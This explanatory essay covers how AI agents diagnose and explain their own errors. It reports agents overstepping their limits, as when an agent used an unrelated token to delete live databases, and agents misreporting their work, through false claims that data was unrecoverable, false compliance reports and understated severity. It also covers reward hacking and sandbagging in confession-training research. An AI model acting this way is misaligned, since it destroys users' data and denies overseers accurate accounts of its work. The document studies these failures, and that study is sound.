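# Why AI agents struggle to diagnose their own errors and to know what users think happened

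## What the agent has to do after a mistake

An AI agent is a software system, now usually a language model with access to tools, that takes a series of actions towards a user's goal. Agents write and run code, query databases and send messages, often for long stretches without a person watching each action. To repair a mistake, an agent must be able to diagnose itself, which means detecting, locating and explaining its own error. It also needs a form of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from them, because an explanation that ignores what the user believes can be true and still leave the user misinformed. Two accidents with coding agents, in July 2025 and April 2026, show the limits of both abilities.

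### A deletion and a confession

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depend on. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command, volumeDelete, to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's infrastructure. The deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy Crane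 could restore was three months old.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. Its reply opened with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", apparently one of its instructions. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", without checking whether the two environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It also said it had acted unasked to "fix" the mismatch. Crane published the reply as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing".

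In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the request carried a valid token with account-wide access and that the company's interface immediately ran the deletion on a production volume, as it would have for any script. Crane and Abdelwahab print the same command, so there is no doubt about which action did the damage.

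Only some of the rest of the confession can be checked against other evidence. A log of the run could confirm whether the agent opened Railway's documentation beforehand, since opening a page leaves an entry. Crane says that the rules in the reply are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with his own project's. But the rule that the agent quoted at most length forbids destructive commands to git, a version-control system, and the deletion was a request to Railway. The agent connected the two by calling the deletion "far worse than a force push". The only evidence that the agent guessed, and that it was trying to fix the mismatch, is text it produced afterwards. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent "decided" deletion was a reasonable step, but this is an interpretation, since Railway could observe only the request it received. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted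 our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of such details for this reason.

The confession wrongly described the deletion as irreversible. Crane later confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite. Crane did not know this at the time, and there is no sign that the agent did either.

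### Where the confession came from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. The numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, between the input and the probabilities are called activations. Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a program that detects commands in the model's output, runs them, and appends the results to the sequence. This growing sequence, called the transcript, also holds the standing instructions, the user's requests, and the model's earlier output. Serving software may keep activations for a while to save computation, but the model's weights do not change during a run, so the transcript and any notes the agent has saved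 to files are its only lasting record of what it did.

When a user asks about a mistake afterwards, the agent therefore generates a new reply. If T is the PocketOS transcript up to the moment before the deletion, the agent sampled the command from P(command | T), the probability of each possible command given that text. It sampled the confession from P(reply | T, command, result, question). Only the confession was generated with the disaster and a demand for an explanation among its inputs. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the confession describes how the agent generated the command.

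The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a programmer's commentary on the case, argues that a language model cannot confess to anything, and that this one could list the rules it had broken only because "those rules are in its context window", the text a model can take in at once. The explanation for the list of rules seems right. An apology also doesn't show that anything happened. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* illustrates this with a prompt that reproaches ChatGPT for having advised a start-up, a month earlier, to hire a giraffe as its chief executive.

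But it does not follow that a language model cannot explain its reasoning at all, as the commentary claims. When a model processes an old transcript again, its activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. If the text is unchanged, these activations are almost the same as those that preceded the original command. The model may therefore have had access to some of the information that led to the deletion when it wrote its later reply. Experiments are needed to find out whether models use such information, because one confession cannot establish it.

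People who examine a run from outside may have less information than the model did. Many current models write out long reasoning before they act. In *Transcripts no longer exported in full*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, Cursor explained that the model providers pass on only a summary of this reasoning, so its exported transcripts can't include more than that. If the agent wrote down a guess about staging before it deleted the volume, Crane might never have seen it.

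People are in a similar position more often than they suppose. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Position had a strong effect, with 40% choosing the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody named position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters raised it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices using shared notions of what usually causes such choices. On that account, their explanations are correct whenever the true cause happens to be a plausible one.

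A model can be right about itself without having looked, so we need two terms. A self-report, meaning anything a model says about its own states, reasons or behaviour, is faithful if it matches what the model actually does. It is grounded if the internal process it describes also produced it. A shopper who chose by quality, but mentions quality only because shoppers usually do, gives a faithful report that isn't grounded. The agent's "I guessed" would be faithful if the activations before the deletion represented the volume as part of staging. It would be grounded only if that representation also helped produce the sentence in the confession, which a careful stranger could have written from the log.

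Ungrounded reports will tend to be right about ordinary errors and wrong about unusual ones, which are the errors users most need explained. Faithfulness tests compare a model's explanation with its behaviour, but they do not by themselves show that the explanation is grounded.

### A false statement about a rollback

In the earlier case, what the agent said about the world did more harm than what it said about itself. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. When questioned, it gave an admission much like the one PocketOS received, and said it had panicked. Tom's Hardware noted that when asked to rate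 the severity, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he reported the agent's claims that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that the rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

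Lemkin's posts accuse the agent of lying, though Fortune reports that he also considered that it might have been unaware of the recovery options. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Masad had an interest in that explanation, but it fits what else is known. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide described rollback as reversing database changes too. So the correct answer existed in writing, but an agent without that page in its transcript would have had to answer with whatever sounded likely. Calling the statement a lie would require evidence that the agent had the correct information and asserted the opposite, and none of the published accounts contains such evidence. A full transcript would at least show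 whether the model had the documentation in its context when it answered.

Lemkin believed that the data could not be recovered, which is a first-order belief, or a belief about the world. He also believed that the agent knew how rollback worked, which is a second-order belief, or a belief about what another party believes or knows. The second-order belief made the agent's false statement about recovery dangerous, because Lemkin would have had no reason to accept it from a source he thought ignorant. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew about such tools, he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them.

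To correct a user, the agent also needs second-order beliefs, which are estimates of what the user thinks happened and what the user thinks the agent knows. Crane took the agent's confession as a first-hand account of its motives. An agent that estimated this belief well would have had reason to add that it was reconstructing its motives from the transcript and could not vouch for them, but the reply Crane printed includes no such caveat.

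### Five steps, and what the user sees when each one fails

After a mistake, an agent has to detect the error, find the step where it occurred, explain its cause, estimate what the user believes about the world and about the agent, and decide what to say.

When an agent doesn't notice its mistake, its progress reports continue as before, and the user learns of the damage some other way, perhaps from a customer at a rental counter. Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained of invented data and false reports that hid bugs in his application. An agent that had missed the bugs would have looked the same to him as one that had noticed them and kept quiet. In both the Replit and the PocketOS accounts, the agent admitted its mistake after the user questioned it.

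An agent can also disclose a mistake without being asked. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian-language news report, describes a developer who had given the newer model Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent wiped all 22 tables. A few minutes later, after routine updates, it wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage. It then wrote that the database was destroyed, that it was at fault, and that it had to tell the developer immediately. The report rests on one user's Reddit post, so it shows that unprompted disclosure can happen but not how often. Even so, it is a counterexample to Abdelwahab's generalisation that an agent which makes a mistake "tends to keep going".

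The same incident shows why locating an error can be harder than noticing it. The Opus 5 agent had used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. That command sounds harmless, whereas the single command that did the damage at PocketOS had "delete" in its name. But the comparison needs a scratch database, which Prisma empties before rebuilding it from the project's files, and in the argument for that database the agent had given the address of the live one. An agent that detects the loss but blames the wrong step will apologise for a step that did no harm and repair something that was not broken, and the user will see the fault again.

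A wrong account of the cause is harder for the user to recognise, because it may read very well, and it can leave the user with the wrong remedy or none. "I panicked" gives the user nothing to fix, whereas an agent that reports a missing document can be given the document. In its PocketOS confession, the agent blamed everything on its own carelessness. That suggests a stricter rule against guessing, but the agent apparently already had a rule against it. Railway instead changed its programming interface so that deletions take effect after 48 hours and customers can undo them in the meantime. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. The Daily WTF also blamed PocketOS, for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it and for having no recent backup outside Railway. Crane and Abdelwahab do not even agree on whether Railway offered narrower tokens. An adequate explanation would have to mention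 much that the agent had never seen.

If the agent misjudges what the user believes, it may write only true sentences and still leave the user with the wrong picture, or with nothing new. Crane knew within minutes that the volume was gone, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether anyone could recover the data. A list of the rules the agent had broken did not include that information.

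Finally, the agent has to choose its words carefully, because poor wording can undo what it got right earlier. The Replit agent correctly said that it had caused the deletion, but then, just as confidently, gave advice that would have left Lemkin without his data if he had followed it. In *Remediation*, a post about what happens after such accidents, the engineer Vanlightly calls it lucky that Lemkin went against the advice. The agent would have helped him more by saying "I don't know whether rollback covers this database; try it before doing anything else" than by expressing remorse.

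There are three main views of how to build agents that can do all this. The first is to give the agent explicit models of itself and of its user, and to work out the explanation from the difference between them. The second is to train the model to report its own faults and track what users believe. The third is to treat an agent's account of itself as one more output to test from outside, however it was produced. These views disagree on five questions: whether a model can detect an error it has just made, whether it can find the step that caused a failure, whether it has any information about itself that an observer lacks, whether an agent can infer a user's beliefs from what the user says and does, and whether knowing those beliefs improves the explanation.

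## First view: give the agent explicit models of itself and of the user

Supporters of the first view think an agent can explain an error reliably only if it has descriptions of how it should work and of what its user believes, in a form that a program can search and a person can read. The agent then computes its explanation from these descriptions. The view is older than language models. It grew out of work on finding faults in electronic circuits and on robots that plan their own actions, and many of its supporters still work on robots. *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical argument for it, that neural networks alone struggle to reason explicitly about a failure, plan around it and discuss it with a person. Current language models do all three fluently, so the argument now has to be about whether their output is correct.

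### Computing a fault from a description

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defined what it means to find a fault using only a description of a system and some observations of it. The system has a fixed list of components. The description, written in logic, covers how each component behaves when it works and how the components connect, but it doesn't need to cover how they break. If an observation contradicts what the description predicts for a system with no faults, at least one component is faulty.

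Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components such that the contradiction disappears if we stop assuming these components work but still assume all the others do. "Minimal" means that no smaller set inside it would also remove the contradiction. Without that condition, "everything is broken" would usually count as a diagnosis.

Testing every possible set takes too long in a large system, so Reiter works from conflict sets. A conflict set is a set of components that can't all be working, given the observation. Every conflict set therefore has at least one faulty member, and a diagnosis must include at least one component from each. Reiter calls a set that does this a hitting set, and he proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. His main example is a circuit of five gates that adds binary digits and gives two wrong outputs. The minimal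 conflict sets are {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1}. X1 is in both, so {X1} is a diagnosis, and the other two are {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. (The algorithm he published for finding hitting sets could miss some diagnoses, and a later note by Smith and Wilkerson, among others, corrected it.)

The method also works for an agent if we put the agent's assumptions in place of the gates. Imagine an agent that sends a request to delete a storage volume, and that has assumed three things:

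- E: the environment label is right, so the environment marked "staging" really is staging.
- S: the agent has read the token's scope rightly, and the token works only in the environment where the agent is working.
- A: the agent understands the hosting company's programming interface, which asks for confirmation before any deletion unless the token has account-wide access.

Afterwards the production data is gone, and the interface never asked for confirmation. If E and S were both true, the request could have reached only staging, so the loss of production data makes {E, S} a conflict set. If S and A were both true, the interface would have asked for confirmation, so the lack of a confirmation request makes {S, A} a conflict set. The minimal hitting sets are {S} and {E, A}, which means that either the agent misread the token, or it was wrong about both the label and the interface.

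Reiter notes that people usually judge a single fault more likely than several because they expect components to fail independently. That would favour {S}, but an agent's assumptions may not be independent. An agent that skipped the documentation could easily be wrong about both the label and the interface, so it would do better to make another observation than to pick the shorter diagnosis.

Checking the token's actual permissions would leave only one diagnosis: {S} if the token has account-wide access, or {E, A} if it is confined to one environment. In the PocketOS case, Railway could have supplied this information. Checking the label would be less useful. A correct label would also leave only {S}, but an incorrect one would rule out {S}, leave {E, A} and introduce a new diagnosis, {E, S}. Reiter proved that such new diagnoses always contain an old one that the measurement refuted. In another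 of his examples, with three multipliers and two adders, one unexpected reading replaces all four diagnoses with four new ones, each containing three components.

An agent that worked this way could tell its user which explanations were still possible and which check would distinguish between them, information that the PocketOS confession left out.

### Explaining a plan to someone with a different model

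Reiter's theory does not include a user, and a correct diagnosis can still mean nothing to the person who receives it. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticised earlier planning systems for explaining their decisions entirely in terms of their own models, calling such explanations a soliloquy. They proposed model reconciliation, in which the agent explains its plan through the smallest change to the user's model needed for the plan to make sense.

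Their setting has two models, each containing a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions with preconditions, effects and costs. The robot plans with its own model, R, and H is the user's approximation of R. C(p, M) is the cost of plan p in model M, or infinity if the plan doesn't reach the goal, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot chooses a plan p that is optimal in its own model, so C(p, R) = C*(R). The plan needs explaining if C(p, H) > C*(H), because the user can then think of a better one.

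An explanation is a set of edits to H, each adding or removing one fact, such as a precondition or a cost. It is complete if p is optimal in the edited model. A search program starts from H and tries edits until it finds the shortest complete explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. To a user who doesn't know this, the tucking looks like wasted effort. A single edit, adding that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to explain it. In the robot's model, moving also requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it, but the robot can leave out both facts because the plan already makes sense without them.

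For example, suppose a hospital robot carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward through the courtyard, which takes 7 minutes, but the user expected it to use the main corridor. The robot's model and the user's model differ on how long three of the four possible routes take.

| Route | Robot's model | User's model at first | After "the corridor is closed" | After "and the lift is broken" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
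| Corridor | closed | 4 min | closed | closed |
| Lift | broken | 6 min | 6 min | broken |
| Courtyard | 7 min | 7 min | 7 min | 7 min |
| Cafeteria | 12 min | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |

At first, the robot's plan is 3 minutes slower than the best plan in the user's model. When the robot mentions the corridor, the gap shrinks to 1 minute. The lift is now the best route in the user's model, so the user wonders why the robot didn't take it. When the robot mentions the lift as well, the courtyard becomes the best route in the user's model too, so these two edits complete the explanation. The user is still wrong about the cafeteria, but the robot has no reason to bring it up.

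The calculation assumes that the user's model is already known. Chakraborti and colleagues say that in practice a robot would have to learn it, which is itself a hard problem. They also assume that the user can work out the best plan as well as the robot can, and their basic version counts every edit equally. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that there can be several minimal explanations, and that users have been found to value some more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

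The method has a more serious problem when the agent is mistaken, because every edit has to agree with the robot's own model. Suppose the corridor is actually open and the robot's map is out of date. The user was right, but the program runs exactly as before and produces the same explanation. If the user accepts it, both now wrongly believe that the corridor is closed, yet the explanation has succeeded by the method's own measure. The Replit agent did not run this algorithm, but it passed its own mistaken view of rollback on to Lemkin in the same way.

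The formalism allows a more careful reading. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the planning approach, describes the human's mental model as an estimate of the robot's model, not of the world. On that reading, the robot has truthfully told the user only what is on its map. "My map shows the corridor as closed" would be part of a good explanation of the detour. But the method has no separate model of the world, so it can't distinguish that sentence from "the corridor is closed", and a user who trusts the robot will infer the second from the first. After a mistake, the user needs to know both what the agent believed and that the belief was false. Reconciliation can supply only the belief, and to learn that it was false, the agent needs an observation that contradicts its model and something like Reiter's procedure to trace the contradiction.

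### Letting the user correct the agent

That observation could come from the user. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that either side starts with the right model. In its framework, the robot and the human each have a plan and a prediction of the other's plan. They exchange explanations to minimise the sum of two distances, one between the robot's plan and the human's prediction of it, and one between the human's plan and the robot's prediction of it. The exchange is complete when both distances fall below a small threshold.

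A conversation starts when the human interrupts or does something the robot didn't predict. In the second case, the robot says what it expected and what it saw, and asks the human to clarify. A language model then judges which facts the human or the robot lacks. The robot announces the change and asks the human to restate it.

This is fairer to the user, but the distances measure agreement, so two parties who share the same out-of-date map would predict each other perfectly. Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment, for which they report no results, but it would not test false beliefs either. Participants would plan and host a dinner party with a robot, and both sides would start with correct but possibly incomplete information, so their combined facts would give the truth.

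*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests a system for cases where the robot is wrong. The system runs on a wheelchair with a robot arm, for people with severe motor impairments. The user asks why the robot can't do something, such as grasp a greenish cup. A language model compares the question with the robot's database of known objects, the objects currently in view, and its lists of available and blocked actions. Depending on where the comparison fails, the robot answers that it doesn't know this kind of object, that it hasn't located one, that it can't perform the action, or that a precondition is missing. If the comparison finds no problem, the robot answers that the action should be possible.

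The user can then contradict the robot, for instance by telling it that a drawer it has recorded as open is closed, and the robot changes its record. If they disagree about an object the robot hasn't located, it first looks for the object in its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

Besch and colleagues tested this on a simulated copy of the robot, running 40 episodes three times each. Each episode consisted of a photograph, a matching world model and a user's question. The system explained unlocated objects correctly in 100% of runs and missing preconditions in 78.8%, and 78.1% of its recovery suggestions were correct. Many of the failures on preconditions came from odd names in the robot's database, such as "ikea bagganas", a product name, for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92.4%.

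They also gave the photographs and questions to the same vision-language model without the robot's records, and it did considerably worse on all three tasks. This comparison isolates what the explicit models contribute, but the result is less impressive than it looks because the right answers depended on records that the unaided model couldn't see. One author and a language model of the same type as the one under test scored the answers, and their scores agreed closely. No users took part in the evaluation.

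The repair relies on the user being right. When the user says the microwave is open, the robot overwrites its record, and Besch and colleagues describe no check on the user's claim. This is sensible when the user can see the microwave, but Lemkin couldn't see whether rollback covered his database, and Crane couldn't see Railway's offsite backups. If a user in that position wrongly corrected an agent that worked this way, the agent would adopt the mistake. The user also can't repair every gap, because teaching the robot a new kind of object or a new skill often takes an expert.

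### Self-models written by developers

A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology has built explicit self-models for agents that rely on language models, using a format called Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK). *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents* (Sushri, Dass and colleagues, 2024) describes the TMK model of VERA, a program in which learners build and simulate models of ecosystems. A task is something the agent is meant to do, such as finishing an ecology experiment, along with its inputs and outputs. A method is the series of states and transitions by which the agent carries out a task. Knowledge covers the concepts that tasks and methods refer to. Large tasks and methods break down into smaller ones.

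VERA's developers wrote this model by hand from the software's documentation. When a user asks how VERA works, GPT-3.5 Turbo classifies the question, a search program retrieves the most relevant parts of the model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turns them into an answer. The developer of the explanation module rated the answers to 66 questions, and another researcher reviewed some of the ratings. Every answer got a high rating for accuracy and for covering the relevant information, and all but one got a high rating for keeping to the point. Sushri and colleagues acknowledge that their familiarity with the system may have influenced the questions and the ratings.

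These answers also come from a description of VERA's design, not from a record of what it did. The agent could correctly explain how a simulation should run but miss that a particular run had gone wrong.

*A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) applies the same kind of self-model to errors. The paper's agent, SAMI, introduces students in a large online master's programme to others with similar interests, and has served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters. It uses ChatGPT to extract facts such as hobbies and locations from students' posts, stores them, and looks for matches. Sometimes it invents, misses or misreads a fact. For example, it might record that a student lives in Seoul when they live in Atlanta.

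Kim and colleagues added a second layer that runs when a user complains. It compares the complaint with the task descriptions in SAMI's TMK model and picks the closest match. It then retrieves the student's original post and the stored facts, and ChatGPT classifies what went wrong. A table links each task to a function that repairs its results. The agent runs the function, corrects its record of the user, and sends the user a step-by-step account of what it changed and why. *A Metacognitive Architecture for ToM Revision in AI Agents*, also from Georgia Tech, presents a two-layer design of this kind for revising an agent's theory of mind and explaining the revision to the user. Theory of mind here means the agent's interpretation of what the user is like and thinks.

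To test the design, Kim and colleagues built 20 cases from real student data, five each for invented facts, missed facts, misread facts and simple updates by the user. They planted an error in each case in the first three groups and wrote short complaints in the style of real ones. The agent identified the right task and type of error in 15 cases, made the right correction in 18, and gave an explanation that the researchers judged correct and complete in all 20. It did all three in 15 cases, including all five user updates, so it fully handled 10 of the 15 actual errors. In a preliminary analysis, it succeeded in all 20 cases when the complaints were more detailed.

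The perfect score for explanations reflects how accurately the agent described its revisions, not whether it understood how the errors arose. In five cases, the agent got the task or the type of error wrong, but the raters still judged its explanation correct and complete. A user needs to know how an error arose to tell whether it will happen again.

SAMI also didn't detect any of these errors itself. Users reported them, and a complaint like "I don't live in New York" nearly states the correction. SAMI's model of its users consists mostly of where they live and what they enjoy. It doesn't cover what they think the agent did, which Crane's agent would have needed to model.

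### Faults that the model leaves out

The main objection to the first view is that an agent can't diagnose a fault that its model doesn't cover. Reiter concedes that his own theory can't handle the bridge faults in digital circuits that Davis had analysed, because the theory needs a list, fixed in advance, of the components that might fail.

In the toy deletion example, such a case arises if E, S and the label on the volume are all in order but staging and production share one volume, though the description was written on the assumption that they were separate. The agent sees that the production data is gone, finds the same conflict sets as before, and again blames either the token, or the label and the interface together. Both diagnoses are wrong, and nothing in the procedure marks them as doubtful. If the agent then checks the token and the label and finds both correct, the contradiction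 remains whatever it assumes about the interface, so by Reiter's theorem no diagnosis exists. A thorough agent can therefore discover that its description must be false, but it can't use the theory to find out which part is missing.

Thierauf and colleagues offer one way to cope with unlisted causes. Their robot keeps statistics on how often each of its actions succeeds in different "contexts", such as normal operation or a jammed gripper. It compares the outcomes of its last few actions with each context and adopts the one that fits best. In one demonstration, they cut the power to its motors. Before the cut, the robot estimated its chance of fetching a certain part at 0.96. After several commands failed, its estimate fell to 0, although it hadn't tried to fetch the part in the meantime and couldn't observe the power failure.

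The robot can therefore work out what a fault will prevent without knowing the cause, and if no context fits, it can create a new one. This helps it detect faults and warn the user. In an online study of 20 people, viewers trusted the robot more when it explained its failure or found another way to do the task. But the robot can say "my gripper is jammed" only if somebody has already labelled that context, and for a new fault it has only numbers. The method also needs the same actions to recur often enough to build up statistics, so it may not help with an error that a coding agent makes only once, such as deleting a production database.

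The objection is stronger for agents built on language models, because nobody has a description of a large neural network that could be used to calculate what it should do in each case. One reply, found in the Georgia Tech group's work, is to describe the agent around the network and treat the network as a single part. In Kim and colleagues' self-model, "Identify and Extract Entities" is one task, and its method is simply ChatGPT. The agent can conclude that this step went wrong and repair the result without knowing what happened inside ChatGPT. Reiter's theory supports treating the network this way, since it requires a description only of how a component behaves when it works. The agent can also decline to answer, reporting that it found no relevant task if no task description is similar enough to the complaint.

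The reply works well for SAMI because correct extraction is clearly defined. The student's post either gives Seoul as the current home or it doesn't. The reply is much weaker for an agent like PocketOS's, where the language model chose the steps, interpreted the error message and decided it could use a token from an unrelated file. If all of that counts as one component, the diagnosis will usually be that the language model made a mistake, which Crane already knew.

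A classical planner computes its plan from its model, so an explanation drawn from that model describes what produced the plan. A TMK description of a language-model agent, however, is a separate document that developers have to keep up to date, as Kim and colleagues did over successive deployments. The network's answers don't depend on whether the description is right, so an explanation drawn from it may not describe what produced them.

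An explicit model could still have covered much of what went wrong at PocketOS. A developer can write down what a token permits, which volumes environments share and how a deletion command behaves, and a program can check all three. With such a description, the agent could have reported, perhaps even before it sent the command, that the token gave access to production and that the interface would not ask for confirmation. But it could not have used the description to find out why the model guessed.

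## Second view: train the agent to report on itself and to model the user

Supporters of the second view look inside the network for the reason it made a guess. They argue that a large language model already has information about its own behaviour, since the weights that produce its actions also produce its reports. They also think it forms some picture of the user from what the user writes. Ordinary training rewards useful answers but does little to reward putting this information into words accurately. On this view, the right training can make the model state what it already has, so nobody has to write a self-model or a user model by hand.

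Some models report their misconduct truthfully without special training, but users can't rely on this. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a study of agents that break rules in realistic work environments, sorted the final reports that 12 models wrote after a violation. Two small open models, Gemma 4 26B and Muse Glimmer 30B, falsely claimed to have complied in 12 of 20 and 12 of 19 runs, respectively, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did in 10 runs. Many other reports described the forbidden action without calling it a violation, which would alert only a user who already knew the rule. The six models that broke the most rules disclosed the violation in 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 runs, while the other six disclosed it in most of theirs.

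Models can also understate the severity of misbehaviour they admit to. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models' severity ratings of their own misbehaviour with those of an outside judge. Of the 478 self-reported cases that the judge rated medium or high, the models had rated 474 low.

### A report with its own reward

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a training method called confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written by four of those researchers, explains the reasoning behind the method and adds new results. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score, or reward, often comes from a second model, the judge. The model being trained can learn to get high scores from the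 judge without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In confession training, the model first answers as usual. After a further prompt, it writes a report that lists the objectives a good answer should have met, assesses whether its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge scores the report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the answer's reward. Barak and colleagues compare this to a tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

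Separating the two rewards matters because it can make an honest report earn more than a false one. Suppose a model has cheated on a task and the judge has already given the answer a reward of 1. The report earns another 1 if the judge accepts it, which happens with probability h for an honest admission and d for a false denial. With separate rewards, the model's expected total is 1 + h if it admits the cheating and 1 + d if it denies it, so admitting earns more whenever h is greater than d. If the model lost its answer reward by admitting the cheating, its expected total would be only h for admitting and still 1 + d for denying, so admitting could never earn more.

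The argument therefore holds only if h exceeds d, but it can hold even if the judge is sometimes fooled. Barak and colleagues expect h to be high when a model has cheated deliberately, because the model can point to the evidence and the judge has only one claim to check.

They tested this with a judge that counted words badly. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, for example alternating between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy kept rising until it was close to 100%. Apparently, even a judge that counts badly can confirm that a particular sentence is too short once the confession points it out.

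Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training, on evaluations unlike the training tasks. Each evaluation defined bad behaviour in its own way, and a separate judge checked whether the confession acknowledged that behaviour. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the untrained model already rarely admitted to things it hadn't done. When the model had behaved badly, the trained version more often counted the behaviour as a failed objective, while the untrained version tended to say it was unsure.

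One evaluation had the opposite result. It tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After training, fewer confessions fully acknowledged the sandbagging. In most of the incomplete confessions, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the threshold, a motive that a user can't get from a log.

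The training may not have made the model more honest. A model that says it is unsure isn't lying, and a model that learns to check its work more carefully will admit more faults even if it is no more honest. A better test would be to apply the training to a model that gives false confessions and see whether it stops.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, started with dishonest models and tested other ways to make them honest. In five settings, Claude models made statements that, on the available evidence, they knew to be false. Further training on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Training a separate honest persona into the model worked less well than these simpler methods. So honesty training can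 carry over to new situations, but it may not need a separate channel.

Just asking for a separate report doesn't seem to help much either. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model filled in a record about its own conduct while writing its answer. The record matched the answer's prose, so a reader would have learned little more from both than from either one.

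All these methods depend on the model recognising its fault. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely not to confess when they had been confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. In the calculation above, a confused model can't point the judge to the evidence, so h is low. If the Replit agent believed that rollback didn't cover databases, an honest confession would have repeated the mistake. The model also writes the report's list of objectives itself, so it may leave out the one it violated. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions may miss such "unknown-unknowns".

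They do think a confessing model has one advantage over an outside monitor. It has the same weights as the model that acted and can draw on the activations from the original run, including any reasoning it never wrote down. As of January 2026, they had not measured how much this helps. They suggest comparing confessions about a model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's. If the two are equally accurate, the model may be reading its transcript as any other reader would, and its confessions could be faithful without being grounded.

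Sharing weights also has a drawback, since training the model to confess changes how it does its other work. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on just 770 examples of admitting factual errors. Under questioning, the trained models revealed hidden objectives almost every time, even when instructed to conceal them, whereas untrained models almost never did. But in half of the training conversations, the model first answers a factual question falsely. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the trained model makes more factual mistakes on similar questions. Presumably it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by keeping the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers switch off while the model does its ordinary work.

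### Predicting how an answer would change

Self-explanation training is meant to teach a model to report why it gave an answer, while a confession covers what the answer got wrong. Researchers count a feature of the input as a reason for the answer if the answer changes when they remove the feature and run the model again. These tests give them correct explanations to train the model on.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and three tasks. In the first, the model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a suggestion such as "Hint: A". In the second, it judges the behaviour of someone in a Reddit post, and an instruction frames the story in the first or third person. In the third, it decides whether to refuse a request from a user who claims a certain role. The researchers ran the model with and without the hint, framing or role,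 then trained it to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" Without this training, and given only a few examples, the model gave the right explanation 14–18% of the time.

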